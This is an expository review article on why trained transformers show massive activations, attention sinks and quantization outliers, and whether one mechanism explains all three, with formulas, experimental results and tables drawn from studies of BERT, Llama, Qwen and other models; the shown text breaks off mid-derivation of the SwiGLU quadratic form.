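# Massive activations, attention sinks and quantization outliers: the case for a common mechanism in transformers

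## Three oddities in transformers and the claim that they have one cause

Massive activations, attention sinks and quantization outliers are three irregularities found in trained transformers, the neural networks on which nearly all large language models run. A massive activation is a single internal value roughly a thousand or more times larger than is typical. An attention sink is a token (a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark) that receives a large share of a model's attention although it carries almost no information. Quantization outliers are values so large that they cause large errors when engineers round a model's numbers to low precision to make it smaller and faster.

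Researchers discovered the three oddities separately between 2019 and 2024. A widely held explanation is that the model learns during training to store a constant signal on an uninformative token, because the attention mechanism has no direct way to output nothing. Massive activations, attention sinks and quantization outliers would all follow from this. If the explanation is right, one change to the architecture should fix all three. If it is only partly right, removing the sinks may leave the outliers in place, or the reverse.

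### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer turns each token of a text into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in BERT-base, an early language model from Google). Each position in the list is a channel. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, and each block computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Attention blocks alternate with feed-forward blocks, 64 in all in Meta's Llama 2 7B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write one step as

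$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)), \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $F_i$ is the block, $d$ the number of channels and $\lVert h \rVert$ the length of the vector. RMSNorm keeps the direction of the vector and discards its size: whatever goes in, a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$ comes out. (A learned scale for each channel usually follows; the formula leaves it out because the next matrix can absorb it.)

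In this arrangement, called pre-norm, each block reads a normalized copy of the stream, and nothing normalizes the stream itself. So if one block writes a very large number into a channel, the number stays there until a later block adds its negative. BERT uses the older post-norm arrangement, which normalizes the sum after each block.

Attention is the only place where tokens exchange information. An attention block contains many heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's normalized vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ for that token. For token $i$ the head then computes

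$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The left-hand formula is the softmax. It makes all the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ positive and makes them sum to one. The output $o_i$ is therefore always a weighted average of values. In models that generate text from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Every token can see the first one, and the first one sees only itself.

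A feed-forward block processes each token separately. It expands the token's vector into several times as many channels, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original size.

An ordinary linear layer computes $y = Wx + b$, where $b$ is a bias term, a vector that the layer adds regardless of the input $x$. According to the common-cause hypothesis, transformers build something equivalent to $b$ out of ordinary tokens.

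### How the three came to light

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reported the attention anomaly before the other two oddities were known. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, over half of the heads' attention went to the separator, a marker that closes each passage of text. Most inputs were 128 tokens long and contained two separators, which would together have received about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly. One head linked direct objects to their verbs, and in that head, words that were not nouns mostly attended to the separator. Clark and colleagues guessed that attending to the separator was a "no-op", something a head does when its function does not apply. Below, "no-op" means behaviour that leaves a token's representation almost unchanged.

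Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found the same pattern in text-generating models when an attempt to save memory on long texts failed. When they kept the keys and values of only the latest 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of Llama 2 13B (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks and attributed them to softmax. The attention weights have to sum to one, so attention must go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first tokens are visible to every later token.

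The usual measure of the phenomenon comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For head $h$ in layer $l$, let $A^{l,h}_{i,1}$ be the weight that token $i$ gives to the first token of a text of $T$ tokens. Average it over the text, then count the heads whose average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\alpha^{l,h}_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A^{l,h}_{i,1}, \qquad \mathrm{Sink}^{\epsilon}_1 = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\alpha^{l,h}_1 > \epsilon\right]$$

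In this formula for the sink ratio, $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads in each layer, and the bracketed term is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Gu and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$, and admit that no principle determines the threshold. It is still fairly strict, because a head that spread its attention evenly over every token it can attend to would score about 0.07. On natural text, the sink ratio was 99% in the base version of Llama 3 8B and 77% in GPT2-XL. On random strings of tokens, it was still 91% in Llama 3.

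The measure covers only the first token, so it misses sinks on punctuation. When the input was a single token repeated 64 times, the ratio for Llama 3 fell to zero. All the tokens then have identical vectors and carry massive activations, so the attention disperses among them.

Engineers came across the outliers while working on quantization, which means storing numbers on a coarse grid, typically as 8-bit integers. The simplest variant, per-tensor quantization, uses one step size for a whole array. In *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) rounded both BERT's weights and its activations, the values it computes as it processes text, to 8 bits (abbreviated W8A8). The average score on GLUE, a suite of language tests, dropped from 83.06 to 71.03. Rounding only the weights did not lower the score. Most of the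 drop came from rounding the sum in the residual stream just after the feed-forward block, where a few channels held extreme values.

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) showed that models depend on such channels. Kovaleva and colleagues looked for dimensions where the learned scale and shift of BERT's normalization were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers. BERT-base had two, numbers 308 and 381. In RoBERTa, a close relative, zeroing the 48 parameters in its outlier dimensions raised the prediction loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while zeroing 48 other parameters chosen at random raised it to 2.00.

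In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied these channels in larger models. They defined an outlier feature, for their purposes, as a channel whose values reach a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of token positions. At about 6.7 billion parameters, such features had spread to every layer. Simple 8-bit rounding then made a 13-billion-parameter model predict text worse than one half its size.

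Massive activations were the last of the three to be described. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the residual stream of Llama 2 7B and found at most four very large values among some 40,000. The largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. These values appeared in two fixed channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Their definition of a massive activation, which they describe as loose, is a magnitude above 100 that is also around 1,000 times the median or more.

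Massive activations and outlier features are different things, though they are easy to confuse. An outlier feature is a whole channel with large values at many tokens, whereas a massive activation is a single large value at one token and one channel. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the definition of outlier features from *LLM.int8()* to Llama 2 and found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B, none of them in channels that held massive activations. "Quantization outlier" therefore describes an effect that more than one kind of value can produce.

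### The proposed chain

Part of the common explanation is as old as the quantization work on BERT. Bondarenko and colleagues had already argued that outliers after the feed-forward block lead to extreme query-key products in the next attention layer, and that these make most tokens attend to the separator. In its present form the explanation has five links:

1. For many tokens a given head has nothing useful to contribute. Softmax does not allow it to give every token zero weight, so it can only come close to a no-op by putting its weight somewhere harmless.
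2. An early feed-forward block, the step-up block, writes a massive activation into the residual stream of an uninformative token, usually the first.
3. The normalization in front of each later attention block shrinks that token's other channels to almost nothing beside the huge ones. Its key and value then come out nearly the same for every text.
4. Heads with nothing to contribute attend to this token, which makes it an attention sink. What they add to the stream is a near-constant vector, an implicit attention bias.
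5. The massive activation stretches the range that a low-precision grid has to cover, and the ordinary values lose their detail in the rounding.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists these ideas under separate headings: the limits of softmax, "outlier circuits" and implicit attention bias. All of them are necessary to the chain because they explain different things. When a trained model runs, the massive activation comes first and the sink follows in later layers. The explanation of why training produced this arrangement goes in the opposite order. It starts with the head's lack of a no-op, and the massive activation is a means of supplying one.

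The best early evidence that massive activations act as biases comes from two interventions on Llama 2 7B. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set these activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, and perplexity became infinite. When they instead fixed the activations at their averages over 100 texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model needs these activations but does not need them to vary with the input, which is how a bias term behaves. The experiment does not show whether the bias serves to give idle attention heads somewhere to attend.

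### What "one mechanism" can mean

Papers that speak of a common mechanism do not all claim the same thing, and the claims come apart under test.

Some papers claim that the massive activation produces the sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), for example, traces sinks to a single layer in which the first token's magnitude jumps and its representation becomes nearly identical across inputs. It concludes that sinks are a downstream consequence of this collapse "rather than an artifact of the softmax operation". The contrast seems overdrawn, because softmax may explain why a sink is useful and the massive activation may explain how the model makes one.

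The order in which massive activations and attention sinks appear fits the causal claim. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that massive activations appear two layers before sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia (a family of open research models), and at the same layer in Llama. But this order is weak evidence, because any account in which later heads use an earlier block's output also predicts it. The paper also finds that in GPT-2, positions with larger massive activations do not receive more attention (the rank correlation is −0.11, compared with +0.29 in Pythia and +0.34 in Llama).

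A different claim is that both phenomena meet the same need. Sun, Chen and colleagues lean towards this view when they write that models try to learn implicit bias components during pretraining. They also make the causal claim. The two claims are compatible because the first explains why the mechanism exists and the second explains how its parts connect.

The most deflationary claim is that the phenomena appear together because of a shared design choice. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the co-occurrence "largely an architectural artifact" of pre-norm. They argue that massive activations and sinks have related but distinct functions, and that pre-norm happens to make massive activations convenient for forming sinks. BERT is evidence against this view, since it is post-norm and still shows extreme values alongside attention concentrated on the separator. But it is not a clean counterexample,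 because Bondarenko and colleagues identified BERT's outliers by standard deviations from the mean, a much lower bar than a thousand times the median.

The claims make different predictions, and the table sets them out for three experiments.

| Claim | Erase the massive activations in a trained model | Train a model in which massive activations cannot form | Train a model whose heads can output nothing |
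|---|---|---|---|
| Massive activations cause sinks | Sinks disappear | Sinks do not form | Silent on whether massive activations form |
| Both answer one need | The model loses a constant signal; putting a constant back repairs it | Sinks remain, or some other device takes over | Both disappear |
| A shared design choice makes them coincide | Sinks may disappear, because the trained weights rely on the massive activations | Sinks remain | Either may disappear without the other |

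The column on trained models does little to distinguish between the claims. Training has fitted a model's key matrices to the constant vector that the massive activation produces. Removing the massive activation gives those matrices an input they were not trained on, so the sink may well fail even if the same architecture could have learned to form one by other means. Such an experiment shows only what one set of weights depends on, which may differ from what transformers in general require.

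Removing the sink and measuring the massive activation is even less informative. In a left-to-right model the first token attends only to itself, so its vector depends on no other token. Blocking every later token from attending to it will therefore leave its massive activation unchanged, whichever claim is true.

Training a new model is the better test. A single model with strong sinks and no massive activations would count against the causal claim by showing that massive activations are not necessary for sinks. Such models appear to exist. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a modification called V-scale that suppresses massive activations while sinks persist. Massive activations could still be how standard models produce sinks, which is a weaker claim but still a substantive one. The claim about a shared need is harder to refute, because if sinks survive without massive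 activations, its defender can say that the model met the need in another way. But it does make a testable prediction, shown in the last column, that a model that no longer has the need should show neither phenomenon.

Retraining also has a weakness, because any architectural change alters more than one thing. A new normalization that prevents massive activations also changes the input to every attention head, which can affect what else the heads learn.

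Unlike the other links in the chain, the link to quantization follows from arithmetic and needs no training run to establish. If an array contains a massive activation, a single step size for the whole array has to be coarse. It is not yet clear how many of the outliers that cause problems in quantization are massive activations. If they are, removing them should make 8-bit rounding safe. But some may be the outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues described, which are large at many tokens and in other channels, and the chain proposed so far gives no reason to expect any improvement for those.

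## Why a softmax attention head needs a token to attend to when it has nothing to do

The proposed mechanism starts with an attention head that has nothing useful to add for the current token, such as BERT's direct-object head at a word that is not a noun. Ideally the head would add zero to the residual stream, but softmax always makes it output an average of value vectors.

### What it takes to output nothing

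A head cannot signal that nothing is relevant by giving every token a low score, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores (logits). Subtracting the same number $c$ from every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^{-c}$, which cancels. A head that scores every token at −50 therefore produces the same weights as one that scores every token at +50. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that a near-zero output can only come from how the head divides its attention among real tokens.

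When a head should leave the residual stream alone, it can attend to one token whose value is close to zero. This works better than spreading attention widely and relying on the values to cancel, because the values change with the text, and attention weights that cancel them in one sentence will usually fail in the next. The head could also learn a value matrix that maps every token to almost nothing, but then it could never contribute anything.

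Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show how small that value has to be. Suppose a head gives token $s$ at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, its output has length at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

The other tokens together receive at most $\epsilon$ of the attention, so they can cancel at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$ of the sink's contribution. If the sink receives 99% of the attention and the output is at most 1% of $V_{\max}$, the sink's value vector can be no longer than about 2% of $V_{\max}$. Fesser and colleagues also trained a single head to output zero for some random tokens and copy the rest. In all the runs they tested, the head learned a sink with a near-zero value vector and did not rely on cancellation.

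Concentrating attention this way requires a large gap in logits. Let $N$ other tokens have logit 0 and let the sink have logit $g$. The sink's share of the attention $p$, and the gap needed to reach it, are

$$p = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + N}, \qquad g = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln N.$$

For a share of 99%, the first term is about 4.6. The gap then has to be about 11.5 with 999 other tokens and about 16.1 with 99,999. A share of exactly 100% would need an infinite gap. The required gap grows slowly with the length of the text, but if a head keeps it fixed at 11.5, the other tokens receive 1% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens and half of it in a text of 100,000.

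A head must create this gap for every token with a single pair of query and key matrices. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, work out when that is possible. Let $z_0$ be the normalized vector of the first token and $z_i$ those of the others, and combine the query and key matrices into one matrix $W$, so that token $j$ scores token $i$ at $z_j^\top W z_i$. The head can create the gap whenever every other token's vector has a negative dot product with $z_0$. If $W = -c\,z_0 z_0^\top$ with $c$ positive, the score that any later token $j$ gives token $i$ is $-c\,(z_j \cdot z_0)(z_0 \cdot z_i)$, which is positive when $i$ is the first token and negative otherwise. Increasing $c$ widens the gap without limit.

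Súkeník and colleagues checked this condition in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity between the first token and the 256 tokens after it was never above zero in their test sequences. The geometry therefore allows any head in those layers to direct any set of tokens to the sink.

### From idle heads to outliers in BERT

The connection between idle heads and quantization outliers comes from two studies of BERT-base by one group at Qualcomm. In the first, from 2021, Bondarenko and colleagues traced most of the rounding damage to the residual sum after the feed-forward block in layers 10 and 11. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, rounding all the activations cut accuracy from 84.91% to 42.67%. Leaving that sum unrounded in just those two layers brought accuracy back to 81.24%.

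In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) then checked which tokens carried the outliers at the feed-forward output of those two layers, counting any value more than six standard deviations from the mean as an outlier. Over 97% of them were on delimiters (the separator, full stops and commas). Channel 180 had the most outliers in both layers. Each of BERT-base's 12 heads works on 64 consecutive features, so they matched this channel to the third head and examined what that head did.

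In their examples, the head often put almost all its attention on separators and punctuation, whose value vectors were tiny. Multiplying the attention weights by these values gave a result close to zero, so the head left the representation almost unchanged. In other examples, it put some attention on ordinary words and updated the representations of only some tokens.

The third head clearly behaves like a no-op, but its match with channel 180 is not enough to show that this behaviour causes the outliers in that channel. BERT's query, key and value matrices take all 768 channels as input, so no head has a reserved slice of the residual stream.

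A small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, showed a similar pattern. Most outliers fell on uninformative patches, such as those in the background, and a head in the next layer gave most of its attention to the same patches. The values at these patches were smaller than at other patches, though not as close to zero as in BERT.

From these observations Bondarenko and colleagues derived a four-step hypothesis:

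1. To leave a token's representation unchanged, a head puts most of its attention on a few common tokens that carry little information and can acquire small values.
2. Pushing all the other attention weights towards zero requires a wide range of logits.
3. Layer normalization shrinks extreme values before they reach the attention block. The preceding feed-forward block therefore has to write very large numbers for a wide enough range to survive.
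4. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so gradient descent always has some reason to enlarge the outliers further.

The second step is the arithmetic of the worked example. The third step is the weak one, because the logits depend on the learned matrices as well as on their input. A model could keep its activations moderate and enlarge the query-key matrix instead, as the constant $c$ does in the construction above. Fesser and colleagues note that enlarging either the activations or the matrix can work, and the toy head they trained developed one dominant direction in its query-key matrix.

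Measurements in language models also complicate the third step. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is shorter than the keys of other tokens, even though its residual stream vector is far longer. The high logit comes from the small angle between this key and the queries, so a massive activation does not help the sink by making the key long. The need for a large gap explains why heads have sinks but not, on its own, why models use massive activations to create them.

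### Heads that switch on and off

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that many heads are active on some inputs and dormant on others, and that they attend to the sink while dormant.

They first showed this in a simple setting. They generated text from 64 characters according to the letter-pair statistics of Shakespeare, except that after a trigger character (a "t", an "e" or a space), the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. They trained a transformer with a single layer and a single head on this text. At ordinary characters, the head attended to the start token, a marker placed before the text, which had the smallest value vector in the sequence. At triggers, it attended to the preceding character and copied it. Deleting the head's output ruined the copying but left the predictions at ordinary characters intact.

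Trained language models contain heads that behave the same way. Guo and colleagues found one in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code from GitHub and attends to the first token on Wikipedia text. A head in Gemma 7B can switch from one token to the next. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that it responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. Of the tokens they plotted, the start token had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe had the largest.

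The apostrophe head is in the first layer, so its sink cannot depend on a massive activation written by an earlier feed-forward block. It also does not need one to get a constant key and value, because the start token enters the first layer with the same vector every time. In deeper layers the model needs another way to keep that vector distinctive and constant, and a massive activation could help.

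Not every head that attends to the start token necessarily has inputs that activate it. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that some of these heads may be expendable, even though the start token itself matters to the model as a whole. This is compatible with the active-dormant account, but under that account, removing a dormant head should harm performance on the inputs that normally activate it. An average over general text could easily miss that harm.

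### Proofs that a sink is necessary

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, turned the switching head into a mathematical problem. The input is a sequence of vectors in which one coordinate marks the start token, a second marks a single trigger at a random position, and a third marks all the remaining tokens. The other coordinates hold independent random content, except at the start token, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the start token, and at every other position it must output zero.

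Ran-Milo proves that for any small $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, if a softmax model with one attention layer has low enough worst-case error, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every non-trigger token gives at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention to the start token.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some non-trigger token left a fixed share of its attention on ordinary tokens. Its output has to be near zero whatever those tokens contain, so the value matrix must shrink many of them to almost nothing. But the same matrix has to pass on their average at the trigger. If two three-token sequences (start, ordinary, trigger) have ordinary tokens that differ in a single content coordinate, the correct outputs at the trigger differ by half that amount, yet the value matrix has shrunk both ordinary tokens to almost nothing. The trigger's own value can vary in strength, but only along one direction,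 so it can't make up the difference if the coordinate is chosen to be one that this direction does not fully cover.

With several layers, the guarantee is only that at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head gave almost no attention to the start token while others formed strong sinks. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task exactly without any sink, by replacing softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one. Trained models that used this function formed no sinks either.

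The theorems' assumptions limit how well they apply to language models. They cover networks made only of attention layers, without feed-forward blocks or normalization, and they require low error on the worst possible input, whereas ordinary training minimizes average error. The task is also defined to require an output of zero. In a full transformer, a later block could subtract a constant that an idle head had added, so the head might not need to output zero.

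Súkeník and colleagues also object to Ran-Milo's assumption that any pair of tokens that can occur somewhere in the sequence can also occur at positions two and three. The proof uses this assumption to reduce long sequences to short ones. The assumption holds when the tokens' content is random and independent, but it is much less plausible for real models, which may add information about position to each token's vector.

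Their own result does not rely on this assumption and accounts for positional information. Under conditions they call mild and report checking in pretrained language models, a head outputs zero for a group of tokens if and only if those tokens attend to a sink. This is closer to what the common-cause hypothesis requires because it applies to heads in general, not just to one invented task.

Neither proof shows that a massive activation is necessary. In Ran-Milo's task, the sink forms even though the coordinate that marks the start token has a value of only 1. The theorems support the link from softmax to sinks, provided that the model needs a head to output zero, but they neither strengthen nor weaken the evidence for a link to massive activations.

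### Keeping tokens from mixing too much

Barbero and colleagues propose a different benefit of sinks. Attention averages information across tokens, and a deep model repeats this in every layer. In simplified transformers without residual connections or nonlinear functions, repeated averaging drives all the token vectors towards the same vector, a result known as rank collapse. On this account, sinks keep the vectors distinct because the more attention a head gives to the first token, the less it mixes the others.

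Barbero and colleagues measure mixing by how much token $j$'s final vector changes when token $i$'s initial vector changes slightly. For a model with $L$ layers they derive the bound

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathbf{v}^{(L)}_j}{\partial \mathbf{v}^{(0)}_i} \right\rVert \le C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}}\, \bar\alpha^{(L-1)}_{k_{L-1},k_{L-2}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

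where $C$ limits how strongly any layer can amplify a change. Each $\bar\alpha$ adds up the attention between two tokens over all heads, plus a term for the residual connection when the two tokens are the same. Every path is a chain of tokens through which a change could travel. When heads move their attention to the first token, the weights along other paths shrink. The first token cannot relay the change itself, because it sees no other token. This is only an upper limit, however, and the derivation ignores the effect of a change on the attention weights themselves.

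To test the idea, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the change through the layers. The change spread much further when they removed the start token. This comparison has a serious confound, because removing the start token also damages the model in general, and the extra mixing may be one symptom among several. In a model of about 120 million parameters that they trained with a start token always in first place, removing the token cut the sink ratio from 91% to almost zero but also raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

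The analysis by Súkeník and colleagues is better controlled. They keep the token vectors and weights fixed and vary only the attention pattern, from every token attending to itself to every token attending evenly to all tokens before it. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the residual connection and $W$ the combined value and output matrix. Let $B$ be the covariance of one token's deviation from the average vector, minus the covariance between the deviations of two different tokens. In their approximation, more even attention makes tokens more alike if

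$$\beta\,\mathrm{tr}(BW) > 0,$$

and less alike if

$$\beta\,\mathrm{tr}(BW) + \mathrm{tr}(BW^\top W) < 0.$$

The second condition can hold when a head's output opposes what is already in the residual stream, so spreading attention evenly does not have to make tokens more similar, although in trained models it usually does. Most heads that Súkeník and colleagues measured in models including Llama 3 8B made tokens more similar as attention became more even.

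This supports the premise that mixing is a danger, but it does not explain why models prevent it with sinks. Diagonal attention, in which each token attends only to itself, also moves no information between tokens. Súkeník and colleagues report that diagonal patterns are common. They argue that sinks are even more common because training penalizes large weights and, over a wide range of settings, a sink needs smaller weights than a diagonal pattern.

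*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens. This division makes sense, because a head that gives 99% of its attention to the sink would add a large vector to every token if massive activations didn't keep the sink's value vector small. It also fits the paper's finding that, with massive activations fully suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector could bring the attention sinks back, because a massive activation is no longer needed to keep that vector small.

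The over-mixing account is less clear about where in the network sinks should appear. Queipo-de-Llano et al. (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, propose that models mix broadly in early layers, restrict mixing in the middle and refine individual tokens at the end. If sinks restrict the mixing, they should be most frequent in the middle layers. However, Barbero and colleagues found that the middle layers of Llama 3.1 were more active and had fewer strong sinks.

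### Which observations separate the accounts

Much of the evidence fits every account. A sink at the first token with a small value silences a head and also stops it from mixing tokens. Larger models have more sinks, but this doesn't favor one account either. Using a sink threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.3, Barbero and colleagues measured a sink ratio of 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B. They had predicted such a rise because deeper models with more heads mix more. But a model with 16,128 heads may also have more specialized ones, each of which would be idle most of the time. Sinks also strengthen with the length of the training texts, which is similarly ambiguous because longer texts contain more irrelevant tokens as well as more opportunities to mix.

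The single-layer models are more informative because they can't average repeatedly. Guo and colleagues and Ran-Milo both obtained strong sinks in networks with one attention layer, so a sink can form without collapse over many layers, and the need to output nothing is sufficient. The apostrophe head also supports this explanation. A general need to limit mixing might explain how much attention goes to the sink overall, but not why this head stops attending to the sink at exactly the tokens where it has something to copy.

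Diagonal heads, in which each token attends only to itself, are evidence against accounts based solely on the need to output zero. These heads avoid mixing tokens but still update each one, so such accounts have to treat them as a separate phenomenon. Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that sinks also bias individual heads towards short-range dependencies, which suggests a further possible function. Neither main account predicts this effect, which concerns what a head does when it is active.

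The length of the sink's value vector is the most direct test of whether a head is idle. Fesser and colleagues distinguish no-op sinks, whose value vectors are near zero, from "broadcast" sinks, whose value vectors have ordinary length and add much the same vector to every token. An attention map cannot distinguish the two. They found both kinds in the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while those in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and gave all patches a nearly identical update. Setting the value vectors to zero made little difference for the first group but disrupted the model's representations for the second.

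These results do not transfer directly to language models. In a vision transformer, every patch can attend to the whole image, so a sink can collect information and pass it on. In a left-to-right model, the first token can attend only to itself, so it can pass on only its own content, which is constant if the start token is fixed. A sink on a later full stop could carry more information because it can attend to the text before it.

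The distinction between outputting nothing and outputting a constant still matters for the common-cause hypothesis, which tends to treat them as interchangeable. A head that uses its sink to output nothing (a no-op sink) should drop it once the architecture offers another way to do so, but a head that uses its sink to add a nonzero vector (a broadcast sink) would still have a use for it. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to vision transformers, the no-op sinks disappeared and the broadcast sinks became more common.

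## How one early layer writes a massive activation

Attention heads in deep layers can use a token as a sink only if its vector stands out from the others and is nearly the same in every text. In most large language models, massive activations give the sink token such a vector. These activations appear abruptly. In Llama 2 7B, the first token's values are of ordinary size after layer 1 (a layer is an attention block followed by a feed-forward block), but two of them are in the thousands after layer 2.

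### From the step-up block to the step-down block

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tracked the three largest values in the residual stream from block to block in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks, called step-up blocks, write massive activations into a few channels. These values then stay nearly constant through most of the network. Near the end, one or more step-down blocks write values of about the same size and opposite sign into the same channels, which cancels the massive activations.

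The massive activation stays nearly constant across the middle blocks because a pre-norm model keeps whatever a block writes until another block cancels it. The middle blocks also write to the affected channels, but their contributions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activation, so a value of 2,600 changes by about 3 to 26 at each block.

The table gives the positions that Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in six models. Odd numbers are attention blocks and even numbers are feed-forward blocks, so block 4 is the feed-forward half of layer 2.

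| Model | Blocks in total | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

All the step-up blocks are feed-forward blocks in the first fifth of the network. The cancellation is less uniform, often taking several blocks but only a single attention block in Qwen3 14B. For the two Llama models, the step-up positions match earlier measurements by Sun, Chen and colleagues, who saw massive activations first appear in layers 2 and 4.

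The sizes of massive activations vary between models and do not simply grow with parameter count. The largest value was 2,622 in Llama 2 7B but only 1,264 in the 13B model (with a median of 0.4), while some values in the 70B model exceeded 15,000. Mixtral 8x7B reached 7,100 against a median of 0.3. Within one model, the values vary little from text to text. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 in Llama 2 7B, with a standard deviation of 141, and −1,278 in the 13B model, with a standard deviation of 15.

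The model probably cancels the massive activation because it has to make a prediction at every token, including the sink. After the last block, it normalizes each token's vector once more and multiplies it by a matrix to score the possible next tokens. If two huge channels still dominated the vector of a full stop, the model would predict much the same word after that full stop regardless of the preceding text. The step-up block makes the token's other channels tiny by comparison but does not erase them, so the normalization can restore them to their usual scale once the step-down blocks have removed the massive activation.

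### A feed-forward block that squares its input

Most current language models use a feed-forward design called SwiGLU. It multiplies the normalized input $h$ by two matrices, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, passes the first result through a nonlinear function, multiplies the two results entry by entry and projects the product back with a third matrix:

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

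SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences through Llama 2 7B and compared the gate's vector before and after SiLU in the step-up and step-down blocks. For tokens with massive activations, neither the vector's direction nor its length changed much. The block therefore treats these tokens almost as if SiLU were absent, multiplying two linear functions of its input.

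Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and let $D_{ki}$ be the entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ in row $k$ and column $i$. The block's output in channel $k$ is then a quadratic form:

$$y_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot h)(u_i \cdot h) = h^\top U_k h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top.$$

Only the symmetric part of $U_k$, $S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(U_k + U_k^\top)$, affects the result, because $h^\top U_k h$ and $h^\top U_k^\top h$ are the same number. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_m$ of length one, with eigenvalues $\lambda_m$, so

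$$y_k \approx \sum_m \lambda_m (s_m \cdot h)^2.$$

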